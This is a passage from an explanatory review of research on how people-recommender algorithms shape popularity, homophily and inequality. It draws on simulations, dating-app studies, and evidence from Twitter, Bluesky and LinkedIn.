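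The result is more troubling when both groups prefer their own members equally strongly, at 0.8. The minority then starts with less than its share, and Personalised PageRank, Who-to-Follow and two-hops pushed it down further by adding links to the majority. When the preference was 0.7 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, the same three algorithms could raise the minority's visibility. The minority in the worked example was also the more homophilic group and still lost, but it held only its proportional share of follows, whereas a more homophilic minority in the simulated networks usually began with more than its share of top ranks and so had more popular hubs to recommend.

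The common-followed recommender produced both the largest decreases and the largest increases in the minority's visibility. It sharply reduced visibility when the minority was homophilic and the majority was heterophilic, and it could increase visibility when both groups were homophilic.

Node2Vec was the only algorithm that made the distribution of followers more equal. It recommends the user whose embedding points in the direction most similar to that of the person receiving the recommendation. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that this similarity depends only partly on popularity. A popular user whose followers are spread across the network isn't especially close to any one of them.

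The benefit depends on how the system compares embeddings. Suppose a user's embedding is (1, 0), one candidate's is also (1, 0), and another's is (3, 3). Node2Vec's suggestions used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the first candidate scores 1 and the second 0.71. The inner product, another common measure, includes length and gives scores of 1 and 3. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a recommender based on inner products, it favoured people with long embeddings and made the number of links per user more unequal. Embeddings therefore don't always weaken cumulative advantage.

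Node2Vec also made the network more segregated where both groups were already homophilic, because it increased the share of links inside each group. Ferrara and colleagues assumed that all five algorithms made equally relevant suggestions, so their comparison doesn't show whether users would have wanted the less popular people Node2Vec recommended.

### Whether users accept people from the other group

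Users in the Ferrara simulation accepted every top suggestion. Fabbri and colleagues tested four other rules: users took the first of the three suggestions, took one at random, favoured higher positions, or mixed these habits. The choice of rule hardly changed the minority's exposure. But none of these rules included a preference for people from the user's own group, and that preference matters more than a name's position in the list.

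In the worked example, 15% of the people a random two-step walk suggested to Ana were minority members, compared with 10% of those she already followed. If she accepts minority members half as often as majority members, they make up only 8% of the people she adds, and her circle becomes less mixed. This happens whenever she accepts minority members less than about 63% as often as majority members.

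This partly explains a disagreement about the effects of befriending friends of friends. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) proves for several standard models that connecting friends of friends reduces segregation, even in a homophilic population, as long as every such pair is equally likely to connect. By contrast, Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) find in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* that, under some conditions, the process can greatly amplify a small preference for one's own group.

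In *Network Inequality through Preferential Attachment, Triadic Closure, and Homophily*, Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) varied newcomers' preference for their own group as they grew simulated networks of 5,000 people with a 20% minority. Each newcomer made three links, some to people anywhere in the network and some to friends of friends. When newcomers chose among friends of friends without favoring their own group, segregation and the gap between the groups both fell. When they favored their own group at this stage too, segregation did not change.

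Bachmann and colleagues then compared their model with fifty years of collaborations and citations in physics and computer science. In the version that best explained the gender gaps, people favoured both popular colleagues and those of their own gender, including when they chose among friends of friends. This is evidence against assuming that people choose without bias, at least in science. But it concerns friend-of-friend links in general, and a recommender may change how people choose by showing them a stranger's profile.

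### Arrivals, departures and dropped links

In the Fabbri simulation, links formed only through the recommender, and no users joined or left the network. By the last round, the recommender had added roughly two million links to the original 2.8 million. On real platforms, people also find each other without recommendations. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that recommendations produce over half of new links, which would still leave a large share forming in other ways.

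Zhang and colleagues simulated a growing network. It starts with two groups of 50 people, and five newcomers arrive at each step. Newcomers link first to strangers and then to friends of those strangers. The model can also remove people, with older accounts more likely to go. For a limited period, a recommender suggests links to everyone, and users accept half of the suggestions. For comparison, the researchers ran the same network without a recommender.

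A recommender that picked friends of friends at random made the number of links per person more equal while it was running. After it stopped, inequality rose well above the level in the network without a recommender. People present during the recommendation period had collected extra links that later arrivals lacked, so the well-connected became a shrinking share of a growing population. When Zhang and colleagues made users drop an old link for each recommended one they accepted, the later rise in inequality was smaller. The Ferrara simulation has the same rule and a fixed population, so it could not have revealed this effect.

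Newcomers to the growing network also met friends through links that the recommender had created, so its influence on who met whom outlasted the recommendations. Simply comparing a growing network before and after a recommender is introduced can be misleading. In one such comparison, the recommender's effect on clustering (how often a person's friends are also friends with each other) appeared about twice as large as it really was, because clustering was changing anyway.

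With a homophilic minority of 40% and a heterophilic majority, the embedding recommender favoured the minority, much as Fabbri and colleagues would predict, but the friend-of-friend recommender increased the majority's visibility more. Most majority members in this network were linked directly to minority members, so the people two steps away from them were more often from the majority. The rule that a homophilic minority gains from every recommender therefore doesn't hold for all networks. Fabbri and colleagues tested it only with majorities that were neutral or homophilic.

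### Fixed groups and fixed preferences

Every simulation that includes groups has only two, and nobody moves between them. Espín-Noboa and colleagues acknowledge that using two groups hides people who face more than one disadvantage, such as being both poor and from an ethnic minority. Their model also gives all members of a group the same level of homophily. Exact turning points, such as the difference between homophily of 0.8 in both groups and homophily of 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other, therefore shouldn't be read as thresholds for a real platform.

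The models also assume homophily. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that homophily can emerge among people who have no preference for their own group. In its model, everyone wants one job opportunity. Some people receive several and pass the spare ones to their contacts, but each link takes time.

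Suppose that privileged people have a 70% chance of finding an opportunity alone and others have a 40% chance. A privileged contact passes one on 20% of the time, and any other contact 5% of the time. Each link also has a downside equivalent to losing 2 percentage points. A privileged person gains 0.3 × 0.20 = 6 points from a privileged contact but only 1.5 from an unprivileged one, and so refuses to link with the latter. Two unprivileged people gain 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 points each by connecting, so the network splits into two groups. After subtracting the 2 points, the privileged rise from 70 to 74 and the others from 40 to 41, so the ratio between them widens even without a recommender. Inequality can therefore grow on a platform that does not try to favour either group, although Dwork and colleagues find that recommending links between the groups can reduce it.

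### Popularity that expires

The most consistent finding in these simulations is that recommenders which reward popularity concentrate attention on a few people, though even that result may depend on followers being permanent. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network with 1,000 users for 60 days under seven ways of ranking posts. Ranking by number of reactions concentrated visibility on a small set of posts, while collaborative filtering spread it broadly over posts and their creators. In the Fabbri simulation, however, collaborative filtering was among the methods that concentrated visibility most.

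One likely reason is that Morini and colleagues removed posts from the feed after 72 hours, so every post soon lost its lead, whereas a person's followers keep accumulating. Their simulated users also picked posts from the feed at random, which weakened the advantage of a high position. However, when the feed gave priority to followed accounts and ranked their posts by reactions, visibility shifted towards creators who already had many followers. The effects were stronger in networks with hubs than in random networks where everyone had a similar number of links.

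In the Fabbri, Ferrara and Zhang simulations, the people recommended to users cannot refuse a link and can have any number of links, so the results apply more directly to following accounts than to mentoring or dating.

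## What models fitted to dating data show

Dating platforms record refusals as well as approaches, so researchers can use their data to study whether favouring popular members leads to more or fewer matches.

*Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, by Çeldir, Cho and Hwang (2024), analyzes data on about 240,000 users of one South Korean platform. The full study, in Çeldir's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), describes 15 months of data, while Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023), mentions three months.

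The platform had about five men for every woman. Each day it showed every member two people of the opposite sex, as cards with an age, an area and one photo. A member could open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the other person could accept or ignore. Members also rated the people they saw on a scale of 1 to 5, and a person's attractiveness score was the average of their ratings from other members.

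Men opened 30% of their cards and wrote to 7.9% of the women whose cards they opened. Women opened 8.4% of their cards and wrote to 1.7% of the men whose cards they opened. Women accepted 9% of the messages they received, and men accepted 41%. These rates work out to about one match per 530 cards.

Çeldir and colleagues found that each extra point in a member's score was associated with 64% more recommendations, after adjusting for sex, age, region, religion, smoking, time on the platform and whether the member had a verified name. At that rate, a member with a score of 4 would be recommended 2.7 times as often as a similar member with a score of 2.

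This doesn't by itself prove popularity bias. A high score means many members like a person, so even a recommender that judged every pair perfectly would show that person often. The analysis has no measure of how well each pair fitted, so it can't show how much of the 64% was excessive.

### A game of recommendation, message and reply

Çeldir, Cho and Hwang model the platform's incentives as a three-stage game. The platform first decides what share of the women it shows to men will be popular. Men then decide whether to write, and finally women decide whether to accept.

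A match with a popular woman is worth q + u to a man, where q is her general appeal and u is his personal taste, a random number between 0 and 1. For other women, q is zero. Each message has a price r, which the platform keeps. Popular women also have better prospects elsewhere, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much choosier this makes them. If messages never pile up, the formulas reduce to

chance that she accepts = (1 − αq) / 2

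chance that he writes = (q + ½) × (chance that she accepts) − r

The second formula contains the first because a man who expects a refusal won't pay to write. With q = 0.5 for popular women and r = 0.05, the results are:

| Women on the cards | Messages per 100 cards | Matches per 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Less popular | 20 | 10 |
| Popular and slightly choosier (α = 0.2) | 40 | 18 |
| Popular and much choosier (α = 0.8) | 25 | 7.5 |

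When popular women are only slightly choosier, showing them produces more messages and more matches, so the same recommendations serve the company and its members. When they are much choosier, men still write to them more often but get fewer matches. A company that earns money from messages would keep showing them, even though showing the other women would produce more matches. In this example, popular women stop attracting more messages than the others only when α reaches 1.

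The full game adds congestion, meaning that a woman becomes more selective as she receives more messages, and men take this into account before writing. Stronger congestion moves both kinds of company towards equal exposure.

On the Korean platform, popular women were 70% more selective than other women, but popular men were only 19% more selective than other men. The evidence for congestion is weaker. Çeldir found that people who received more messages accepted a smaller share of them, but the analysis included only people who had accepted at least one. Anyone in that group who received only one message must have accepted it, so their acceptance rate was 100%. Rates would therefore tend to fall as messages increased, even if nobody felt overloaded.

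### Three simulated platforms

The researchers also trained a model on the platform's data to predict whether one member would open another's card, write, or accept a message. They then simulated 15 months of activity under three rules for choosing the daily cards. Adding up the results for both sexes gives:

| Whom the platform shows | Popular share of women shown | Popular share of men shown | Messages | Matches |
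|---|---|---|---|---|
| People the user will most likely open and write to | 69% | 68% | 661,000 | 126,000 |
| People most likely to end in a match | 52% | 66% | 551,000 | 157,000 |
| People picked at random | 45% | 43% | 279,000 | 52,000 |

The revenue rule produced more than twice as many matches as random choice, and the match rule three times as many. The two rules chose similar men but different women, as the game predicts when popular women are much choosier and popular men are not. The researchers conclude that some bias against unpopular users can increase both revenue and matches.

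The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of popularity, however, because the random platform, which the researchers call "unbiased", ignores fit as well. The match rule raised the share of popular women among those shown to men only from 45% to 52%, yet matches more than tripled. Such a small shift can hardly explain the increase. Most of it probably came from finding pairs who would like each other, or women who readily accepted messages. A fairer test would give all members equal exposure and choose the best pairs within that limit, but the study didn't run one.

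The simulation also seems to leave out congestion. As Çeldir describes it, each reply is a random draw from a predicted probability, and nothing lowers that probability as messages accumulate.

### Why the bias may grow with age

*Beyond Personalization* (2019), an overview of recommenders that serve several parties, notes that a dating platform can lose customers when it matches them successfully. Çeldir, Cho and Hwang therefore extend the game to two periods. Couples who match in the first period leave, but more matches in that period lead more new members to join in the second.

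If the platform has no room to grow, a company that maximises revenue ignores this effect and favours popular women as much as before. The more new members a good reputation would attract, the closer the company's early recommendations come to those that maximise matches. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, popularity bias may therefore be low while a platform is growing and rise once it matures and focuses on revenue.

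This is a prediction of the model, and data from one platform can't test it. A test would require following several platforms as they age or comparing young and old ones. The Korean company also charged members for opening cards and sending messages. Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising have different incentives, which Çeldir leaves for further study.

### How crowding wastes messages

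The opposite argument starts from popular people's limited time. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita and Togashi, 2022) describes "super stars" who receive more likes than they have time to look through. Similar crowding occurs in other markets. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) mentions a large trial of online job-search advice in which gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice.

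Suppose an app has 40 men and ten women, two of them popular, and shows each man one woman a day. Half of the men who see a popular woman write to her, and a quarter of those who see another woman do. Every woman has time to read four messages and accepts half of those she reads. If these averages hold exactly, the app's choices lead to the following results:

| Rule | Men who see each popular woman | Men who see each other woman | Messages | Unread messages | Matches |
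|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show only popular women | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Show all women equally | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Show popular women up to their limit | 8 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

Showing only the popular women produces the most messages but the fewest matches, and nobody sees the other eight women. Equal exposure produces more matches, but the best of the three rules still shows each popular woman to more than twice as many men as each of the others.

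The ranking of the rules depends on the assumptions. If popular women could read every message, showing only them would produce ten matches, more than any other rule. If they had time to read four messages but accepted only a quarter of them, the second and third rules would tie at five. Favouring popular people therefore raises matches only while they have time to read more messages and accept enough of them.

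### When spreading exposure raises matches

Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, tested how much the gain from allowing for crowding depends on whether users agree about who is attractive. In artificial markets, each person's interest in another was a mixture:

interest = (1 − λ) × personal taste + λ × general popularity

The higher λ is, the more people compete for the same few partners. Simple rankings fall furthest behind methods that account for this competition when λ is high. For each potential partner, Tomita's method estimates how many of the rivals that person prefers will also approach them. It then gives each user the best list given that competition, and repeats the calculation as the lists change. On data from about 1,000 men and 1,000 women on a real dating platform, it led to over 10% more expected matches than simpler rankings.

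Those matches are calculated rather than observed, and the calculation assumes that a person looks at the second approach in their queue half as often as the first, and at the third one-third as often.

Spreading exposure doesn't always help. *Fast and Examination-agnostic Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita and Hashizume, 2023) presents a method designed to relieve crowding, which did as well as or better than its rivals in the paper's tests. Tomita later found that the method fell noticeably short of the best ones when differences in popularity were large. Tomita also warns that spreading exposure too aggressively gives some users worse lists to benefit others, which may also be a drawback of fairness algorithms.

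Experiments on live platforms are stronger evidence than simulations because real people reply. *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2023) tested a recommender on a dating platform in Taiwan. The recommender showed users the most suitable people instead of the most attractive, according to NTU Highlights' *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (2023). Recommendations became less concentrated, and users formed substantially more matches than under the competing algorithms. But the new recommender also predicted users' choices more accurately, so either the better predictions or the wider spread of exposure could have produced the extra matches.

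An American study suggests that limited attention affected matches on a dating app, but less than fit did. In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) used a change in the app's algorithm to estimate that each recent match lowered a user's chance of liking another profile by at least 3%. They then built a recommender that took account of this effect and of how likely each person was to return a like. In two field experiments, it increased matches by at least 27%. In their simulations, about 80% of the improvement came from choosing better pairs and 20% from allowing for recent matches.

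The most direct test of a cap on popular users took place on the Japanese app CoupLink. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* distinguishes mutual likes from "effective dates", a measure that lets each woman develop only one mutual like a day into something deeper. If she can expect μ mutual likes, she counts for

effective dates = 1 − e^(−μ)

A woman who can expect one mutual like counts for 0.63, and a woman who can expect five counts for 0.99. The measure therefore favours spreading mutual likes across more women by design. In simulations, limiting each woman to 1.5 expected mutual likes a day cut the total number of mutual likes by about a fifth and raised effective dates by 7%.

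For two weeks in January 2026, CoupLink applied the cap in the region around Tokyo and kept its old system in another region. Women near Tokyo received more likes, but neither mutual likes nor effective dates clearly changed. When the researchers left out the 0.1% of women's daily records with the most extreme crowding, effective dates rose, but total mutual likes still showed no clear increase. Before the test, that top 0.1% had received 4.6% of all recommendations, and their mutual likes led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's. Capping them probably did little harm. Because the test compared only two regions, a local event could also have produced the differences between them.

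### What users prefer and what the platform adds

The choices that a recommender learns from reflect people's expectations as well as their prejudices. On the Korean platform, members seldom wrote to people with lower attractiveness scores than their own. They wrote more often as the other person's score rose above theirs, but less often once the gap exceeded two points. Çeldir suggests that members thought people with such high scores were out of reach. If so, a system that treats every unsent message as lack of interest would underestimate members' interest in those people.

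Platform rules can also change who pairs up while users' tastes stay the same. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a dating platform where users normally had to pay to find out whether someone liked them. Users who got this information free matched with people less similar to themselves, so some of the resemblance between partners on that platform came from its design.

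Preferences still explain much of the resemblance between partners. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely estimated users' preferences on an American dating site in 2010 and calculated which couples would form if nobody could find a better partner willing to accept them. According to Çeldir, the predicted resemblances between partners largely agreed with those the researchers observed.

Racial preferences also appear where no algorithm chooses the candidates. In a speed-dating experiment, Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) found that women had stronger preferences for partners of their own race than men did. Lin and Lundquist (2013) studied messages on an American dating site and found that white graduates were more likely to contact and answer white people without a degree than black people with one. The Korean data don't include race or ethnicity, so they can't show whether the link between attractiveness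 scores and recommendations disadvantaged any ethnic group.

An app can turn such preferences into rules, as Hinge does with its dealbreakers. The American app that Rios and colleagues studied applies the same kind of two-way filter to users' stated preferences, including those about race. If 30% of majority members exclude a minority, each minority member loses 30% of majority candidates before any ranking begins. The algorithm may then widen the gap by learning from past choices and ranking minority members lower for the 70% who did not exclude them.

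To separate the two effects, an app could show randomly chosen profiles to some of those remaining users. Suppose these users like minority profiles 90% as often as majority profiles, but the normal ranking gives minority members half as much exposure as majority members. Users' preferences alone would not justify so large a gap, and the company would have reason to suspect its algorithm, as Breeze did.

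## What has been observed and tested on live social networks

Introducing a people recommender sometimes visibly changes a social network. Twitter is the best-documented case and, though now historical, still provides the clearest before-and-after comparison.

### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and extended it to all users within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) reports that users created 7.7 million new follows a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after. Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the increase remained when the researchers allowed for user growth, so the recommender very probably caused most of it. *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017) mentions a similar jump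 in new links when Facebook introduced "People You May Know".

Users with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new ones roughly 15% faster than before, while users with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster.

One might guess that Twitter simply suggested celebrities too often, but the evidence points elsewhere. Su and colleagues proved that in a randomly wired network, a two-step random walk suggests people roughly in proportion to their followers:

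chance of suggesting j ≈ followers of j / all follows in the network

Twitter suggested accounts roughly in proportion to their follower counts. In logs from October 2015 (those from 2010 no longer existed), the number of suggestions per follower varied by at most a factor of two between small and large accounts, and the largest accounts received fewer per follower than smaller ones.

The gap arose mainly because popular accounts grow slowly on their own. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day, and accounts with more than a million grew by about 0.1%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the smaller accounts grow 17% faster and the larger ones 50% faster, which is close to what happened. Users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion for one of the most popular accounts, perhaps because they recognised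 the name. A recommender can therefore shift attention towards popular people without suggesting them more often than their following would predict.

The shift on Twitter was small compared with those in simulated networks. Accounts with more than 10,000 followers received 25% of new follows before the launch and 29% after it. In the Fabbri simulation, every new link came from the recommender, whereas most follows on Twitter would have happened without a recommender.

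A before-and-after comparison like this can show that the recommender caused a sudden change, but not how the effect developed over a longer period. Some users may have followed people they would have followed later anyway. Su and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate the long-term effect, because the platform and its users kept changing. They sorted users only by popularity, so their results don't show whether women or ethnic minorities gained less.

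Su and colleagues describe an older test in which researchers divided users of IBM's SocialBlue network into groups of about 600 and gave each group suggestions from one of four recommenders. The friend-of-friend method disproportionately favoured popular users there too.

### Lists that people make by hand

Su and colleagues warn that without personalised suggestions, users might turn to published lists of people worth following. Everyone who used the same list would follow the same people, which could concentrate attention even more.

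Later evidence about such lists comes from Bluesky, a network that resembles Twitter. In June 2024 it introduced "starter packs", lists of up to 150 accounts that any user can compile. A newcomer can follow everyone on a list with one click. No algorithm chooses the members, so the packs help show how much concentration arises when people make the recommendations.

Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, collected all 335,416 starter packs that Bluesky users had created by the end of 2024 and the public activity of the network's 25 million users. Bluesky doesn't record when someone uses a pack, so the researchers looked for bursts in which a user followed many accounts at once, and matched each burst to the pack it most resembled. On the busiest day, packs accounted for 43% of all new follows. Over the whole period they accounted for about 309 million follows,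 a fifth of all those on the network, and 94% of these were still in place at the end of the year. Packs probably led to more follows than these figures show, because the method misses people who followed only a few accounts from a pack.

These follows went to a small part of the network, since only about 1.7 million accounts, or 7% of the total, ever appeared on a list. Even if those accounts had shared the follows equally, the Gini coefficient across all users would have been 0.93. That figure overstates the inequality among people who wanted an audience, because many accounts were dormant. In December 2024, only about a tenth of users were active on an average day.

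The follows were also unevenly distributed among the listed accounts. The most-used fifth of packs produced 97% of the follows. The most successful pack, a list of "pro-democracy accounts", produced seven million. If it always held the maximum of 150 members, each gained about 47,000 followers on average, compared with about 180 for the average account on any list.

The button that follows everyone in a pack removes the advantage of a high rank, because the last person listed gains the same follower as the first. Inequality still comes from the choice of whom to list and from some packs spreading far more than others. Accounts listed in many packs had more followers than other listed accounts even before packs existed, and the gap then widened.

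To estimate how much being listed helped users, Balduf and colleagues paired each listed user with an unlisted one who had a similar account age and similar numbers of followers, posts, and likes given and received. They also matched users on the ratio of followers to accounts followed and on the size of Bluesky at the time. The table shows how much more listed users and list creators gained than their matches.

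| Time since listing or creating a pack | New followers, listed users | Likes received, listed users | New followers, creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +39% | +23% | +51% |
| 2 weeks | +57% | +42% | +81% |
| 3 weeks | +71% | +51% | +100% |
| 4 weeks | +85% | +70% | +117% |

Nearly all creators put themselves on their own lists. The 236 who didn't gained only 22% more new followers than their matches after four weeks, so most of the creators' advantage seems to come from being listed.

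Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. When a well-known journalist had just moved from Twitter, curators might list them and users might quickly follow them because both groups already knew the name. None of the matched characteristics measures fame outside Bluesky. Balduf and colleagues calculated that some effect would remain even if a hidden factor made one user in each pair three times as likely as the other to be listed. This is good evidence that listing helped, but it doesn't establish that the gain was 85%.

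Balduf and colleagues also suggest that packs tightened existing communities instead of linking separate ones. They deleted every follow that came from a pack and found that the largest group of mutually reachable users shrank by only about 0.2%. This is weak support because the average user followed 62 accounts with the packs and 50 without them, and deleting a random fifth of the links in such a dense network would hardly disconnect anyone either.

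Hand-made lists have their own risk of unwanted contact, since a curator can add people without asking them. Some users complained that others treated packs as lists of targets to block or harass, and some creators asked for money for a place. Such complaints were rare, and most posts about packs were positive.

### Who appears on the same list

If curators choose people like themselves, hand-made lists can reproduce homophily as well as popularity bias. *Who Belongs Together* (Adleyba and Varol, 2026) examined 2,718 of these lists, called packs, on 17 topics from sport to medicine, and compared the people on each list with accounts on other lists about the same topic.

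Members' posts resembled the curator's more closely than the other accounts' posts did. A randomly chosen member was the closer match 73% to 94% of the time, depending on the topic. Users want some resemblance of this kind, since a list of marine biologists should contain people who write about the sea.

Resemblance to the curator in gender, age or race is harder to justify by a pack's topic. In all 17 topics, members shared the curator's gender more often than the comparison accounts did, though in LGBTQ+ packs the difference could have been chance. The gap was 12 percentage points in packs of visual artists and about 3 points in academic packs. The pattern for race was less consistent. Members matched the curator's race 18 points more often than expected in foreign-language packs and 8 points less often in LGBTQ+ packs. In eight topics, the difference in race matching could have been chance.

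Software inferred these characteristics from profile data and names, and its errors could blur or distort the differences. The sample covers only about 1% of the packs retrieved, because the researchers excluded packs that fewer than five people had used to join. The study reports how often members match their curator, but not what share of all listed people are women or belong to a minority. A preference for one's own gender would give men more exposure in a field where they compiled most of the packs, but it could leave the totals balanced if men and women compiled equally many packs of equal reach.

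Adleyba and Varol cannot tell whether curators sought out people like themselves or listed people they already knew. Members of the same pack followed one another back more often than they followed back outsiders, which fits either explanation.

The Bluesky evidence shows that popular people can become even more popular, and similar people can end up grouped together, even when no algorithm chooses whom to suggest. It doesn't show whether an algorithm would have done better or worse. Bluesky would have had to give some newcomers hand-made lists and others automatic suggestions to test that.

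### How close people stay without a ranked feed

Bluesky also offers a rough baseline for how far users stray from their own circles when a platform doesn't rank what they see, because its default feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, analysed 173 million likes, replies and shares from February to September 2023, before packs existed. At least 81% involved someone the user already followed or someone followed by one of those people. If follow links had been random, with everyone keeping about the same number of followers and follows, the figure would have been 22%.

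New follows were also more common between people closer together in the network. When users first reacted to someone two steps away, 12% followed that person within 30 days, compared with 3% when the person was further away. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how active and well connected users were.

Therefore, not all the closeness in a network with a recommender can be attributed to the recommender. But Bluesky in 2023 is an imperfect example of a network without recommendations. Users could choose other feeds, and they needed an invitation to join, so many probably already knew someone there.

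Two people who follow the same account may form a link because of that mutual connection or because they share an interest. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand separated these explanations with a field experiment on X that randomly varied whether a user and a stranger had a mutual connection. According to *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, the mutual connection itself made a new link more likely. MIT Sloan (2025) notes that shared interests and social context still contribute.

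A platform can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether its recommender has found the people who would suit a user best. A recommender that suggests friends of friends will get many acceptances partly because people like to connect with friends of friends.

### Suggestions at random on Twitter

A platform can measure its recommender's effect much more directly by randomly assigning different suggestions to users. Twitter did this with new users in 2016. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these users were more likely to stay if they followed people from several separate circles, such as colleagues and college friends, instead of one.

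From 4.2 million new users, the researchers selected about 500,000 for whom Twitter could produce both a varied and a uniform list of suggestions. One group saw 20 people from a single cluster of similar accounts, another saw 10 from each of two clusters, and a third saw 20 spread across three clusters. A control group saw Twitter's usual list.

The experiment changed very few people's networks. About 2% of users followed exactly the 20 people at the top of the list, and among them, the single-cluster group followed accounts that were 64% more alike than those the three-cluster group followed. Users who followed 30 people had about equally varied networks whichever list they saw, because they combined the suggestions with their own choices. If a platform rearranges its suggestions to give a group more exposure, that group may gain much less than expected from its place in the lists.

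Among the 2%, variety made no detectable difference to whether users were still visiting Twitter three months later. In observational data, users with varied networks had been more likely to stay, but much of that pattern disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who could have received either kind of list. People who build varied networks probably differ in other ways from people who don't, so researchers using only observational data could easily have attributed the difference to the networks.

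The result covers only newcomers who accepted a whole list, and such users are unusual. They accepted it after being randomly assigned to groups, which could in principle have made the groups less comparable. However, similar shares of each group accepted, and their countries, languages and devices looked alike. The experiment also measured outcomes only for the newcomers, not for the people on their lists.

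### Suggested contacts and jobs on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's experiments with "People You May Know" are more relevant to people's livelihoods than follower counts are, because they connect suggestions to jobs. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly gave members different versions of the recommender, some of which suggested more close contacts and others more distant ones. Company and university researchers later analysed the results for over 20 million members, who made about two billion new connections.

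The experiments tested an old idea in sociology, the strength of weak ties. It holds that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because close friends tend to hear about the same openings. The researchers measured closeness partly by mutual connections:

strength of a tie = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

where M is the number of connections two members share and D₁ and D₂ are their total numbers of connections. Two members with 100 connections each and ten in common have a strength of 0.05. With 40 in common, the strength is 0.25. The researchers also counted the messages that members exchanged after connecting.

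A new job was credited to a connection if the member joined a company where the contact had worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year by then. In observational data, strong ties were associated with more such moves. But people who are looking for work also change their networks, so that comparison mixes cause and effect.

The random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose one version of the recommender leads 1,000 members to make 200 additional distant connections compared with another version, and they find one more job. If the versions differ in no other relevant way, each extra connection leads to an average of 1/200 of a job. The researchers did a more elaborate version of this calculation, using only the differences in connections that the random assignment had produced.

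The advantage of strong ties then disappeared. The chance of a job move rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten and fell beyond that. When tie strength was measured by messages, the weakest ties helped most. Distant contacts also led members to apply for more jobs, especially in industries that rely heavily on software. In less digital industries, close contacts increased applications more.

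These results give a reason to care about unequal suggestions, because they could affect who gets jobs. If every 200 connections led to one job on average, a recommender that brought men ten useful connections a year and women eight would leave every thousand women with ten fewer jobs a year than every thousand men, even though nobody would notice the loss of any single suggestion.

The LinkedIn results also suggest that the usual scoring methods may serve job seekers badly. A recommender that ranks people by mutual connections puts the closest contacts first, but contacts become less useful for finding work once they share more than about ten mutual connections with the job seeker. One inference is that people whose circles include few well-placed workers would see mostly more of the same circle. However, the main results compare industries, not women and men or ethnic groups, and they don't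 show that LinkedIn's ordinary recommender disadvantaged anyone.

The experiments also don't measure what people lose when LinkedIn leaves them off other members' lists, because the researchers followed the members who received suggestions and sent invitations. The measure of job moves can count someone who would have joined a company anyway as a success if the recommender had earlier connected them with an employee there. Counting applications avoids this problem but doesn't show whether members got the jobs. If two members compete for one vacancy, a contact who helps one of them may only change which of them gets it, and comparing members with each other can make that look like a gain in employment.

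### Tests from outside

Twitter and LinkedIn could randomise suggestions because they controlled the software, but independent researchers can seldom do this. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes collaborations between platforms and academics as rare and selective, and notes that companies usually keep their own experiments secret. Open networks such as Bluesky let outsiders build working parts of the service, including recommenders, so they could run randomised tests without the company's help.

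Outsiders mostly study closed platforms by creating accounts and recording what the system suggests. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, did this on Twitter before the 2022 US elections. Each of their 20 automated accounts began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed people Twitter suggested, and the other half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. For comparison, the researchers sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates.

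| How the account found people | Typical followers of those people (Democratic start) | Typical followers of those people (Republican start) | Share leaning to the candidate's side (Democratic start) | Share leaning to the candidate's side (Republican start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suggestions | 396,000 | 232,000 | 41% | 20% |
| Retweets by contacts | 22,000 | 29,000 | 51% | 79% |
| Real users' own choices | 421,000 | 252,000 | 47% | 43% |

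Twitter's suggestions led to people who were far more popular than those found through retweets. But real users followed people who were just as popular as those Twitter suggested, so whether the suggestions appear to concentrate attention on popular people depends on whether they are compared with retweets or with real users' choices. Those choices don't show whom people would follow without a recommender, because Twitter had presumably been making suggestions to the real users too.

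The suggested people also followed one another more than the retweeted people did, but they were more politically mixed. Researchers who measure only these links could therefore mistake a tightly connected group for a politically uniform one.

This test can show what Twitter suggested to passive new accounts in late 2022. The accounts never posted and, unlike real people, they accepted every suggestion. Each began by following one account, so a few chance early suggestions could have influenced all the later ones. Twitter also suspended one account during the test.

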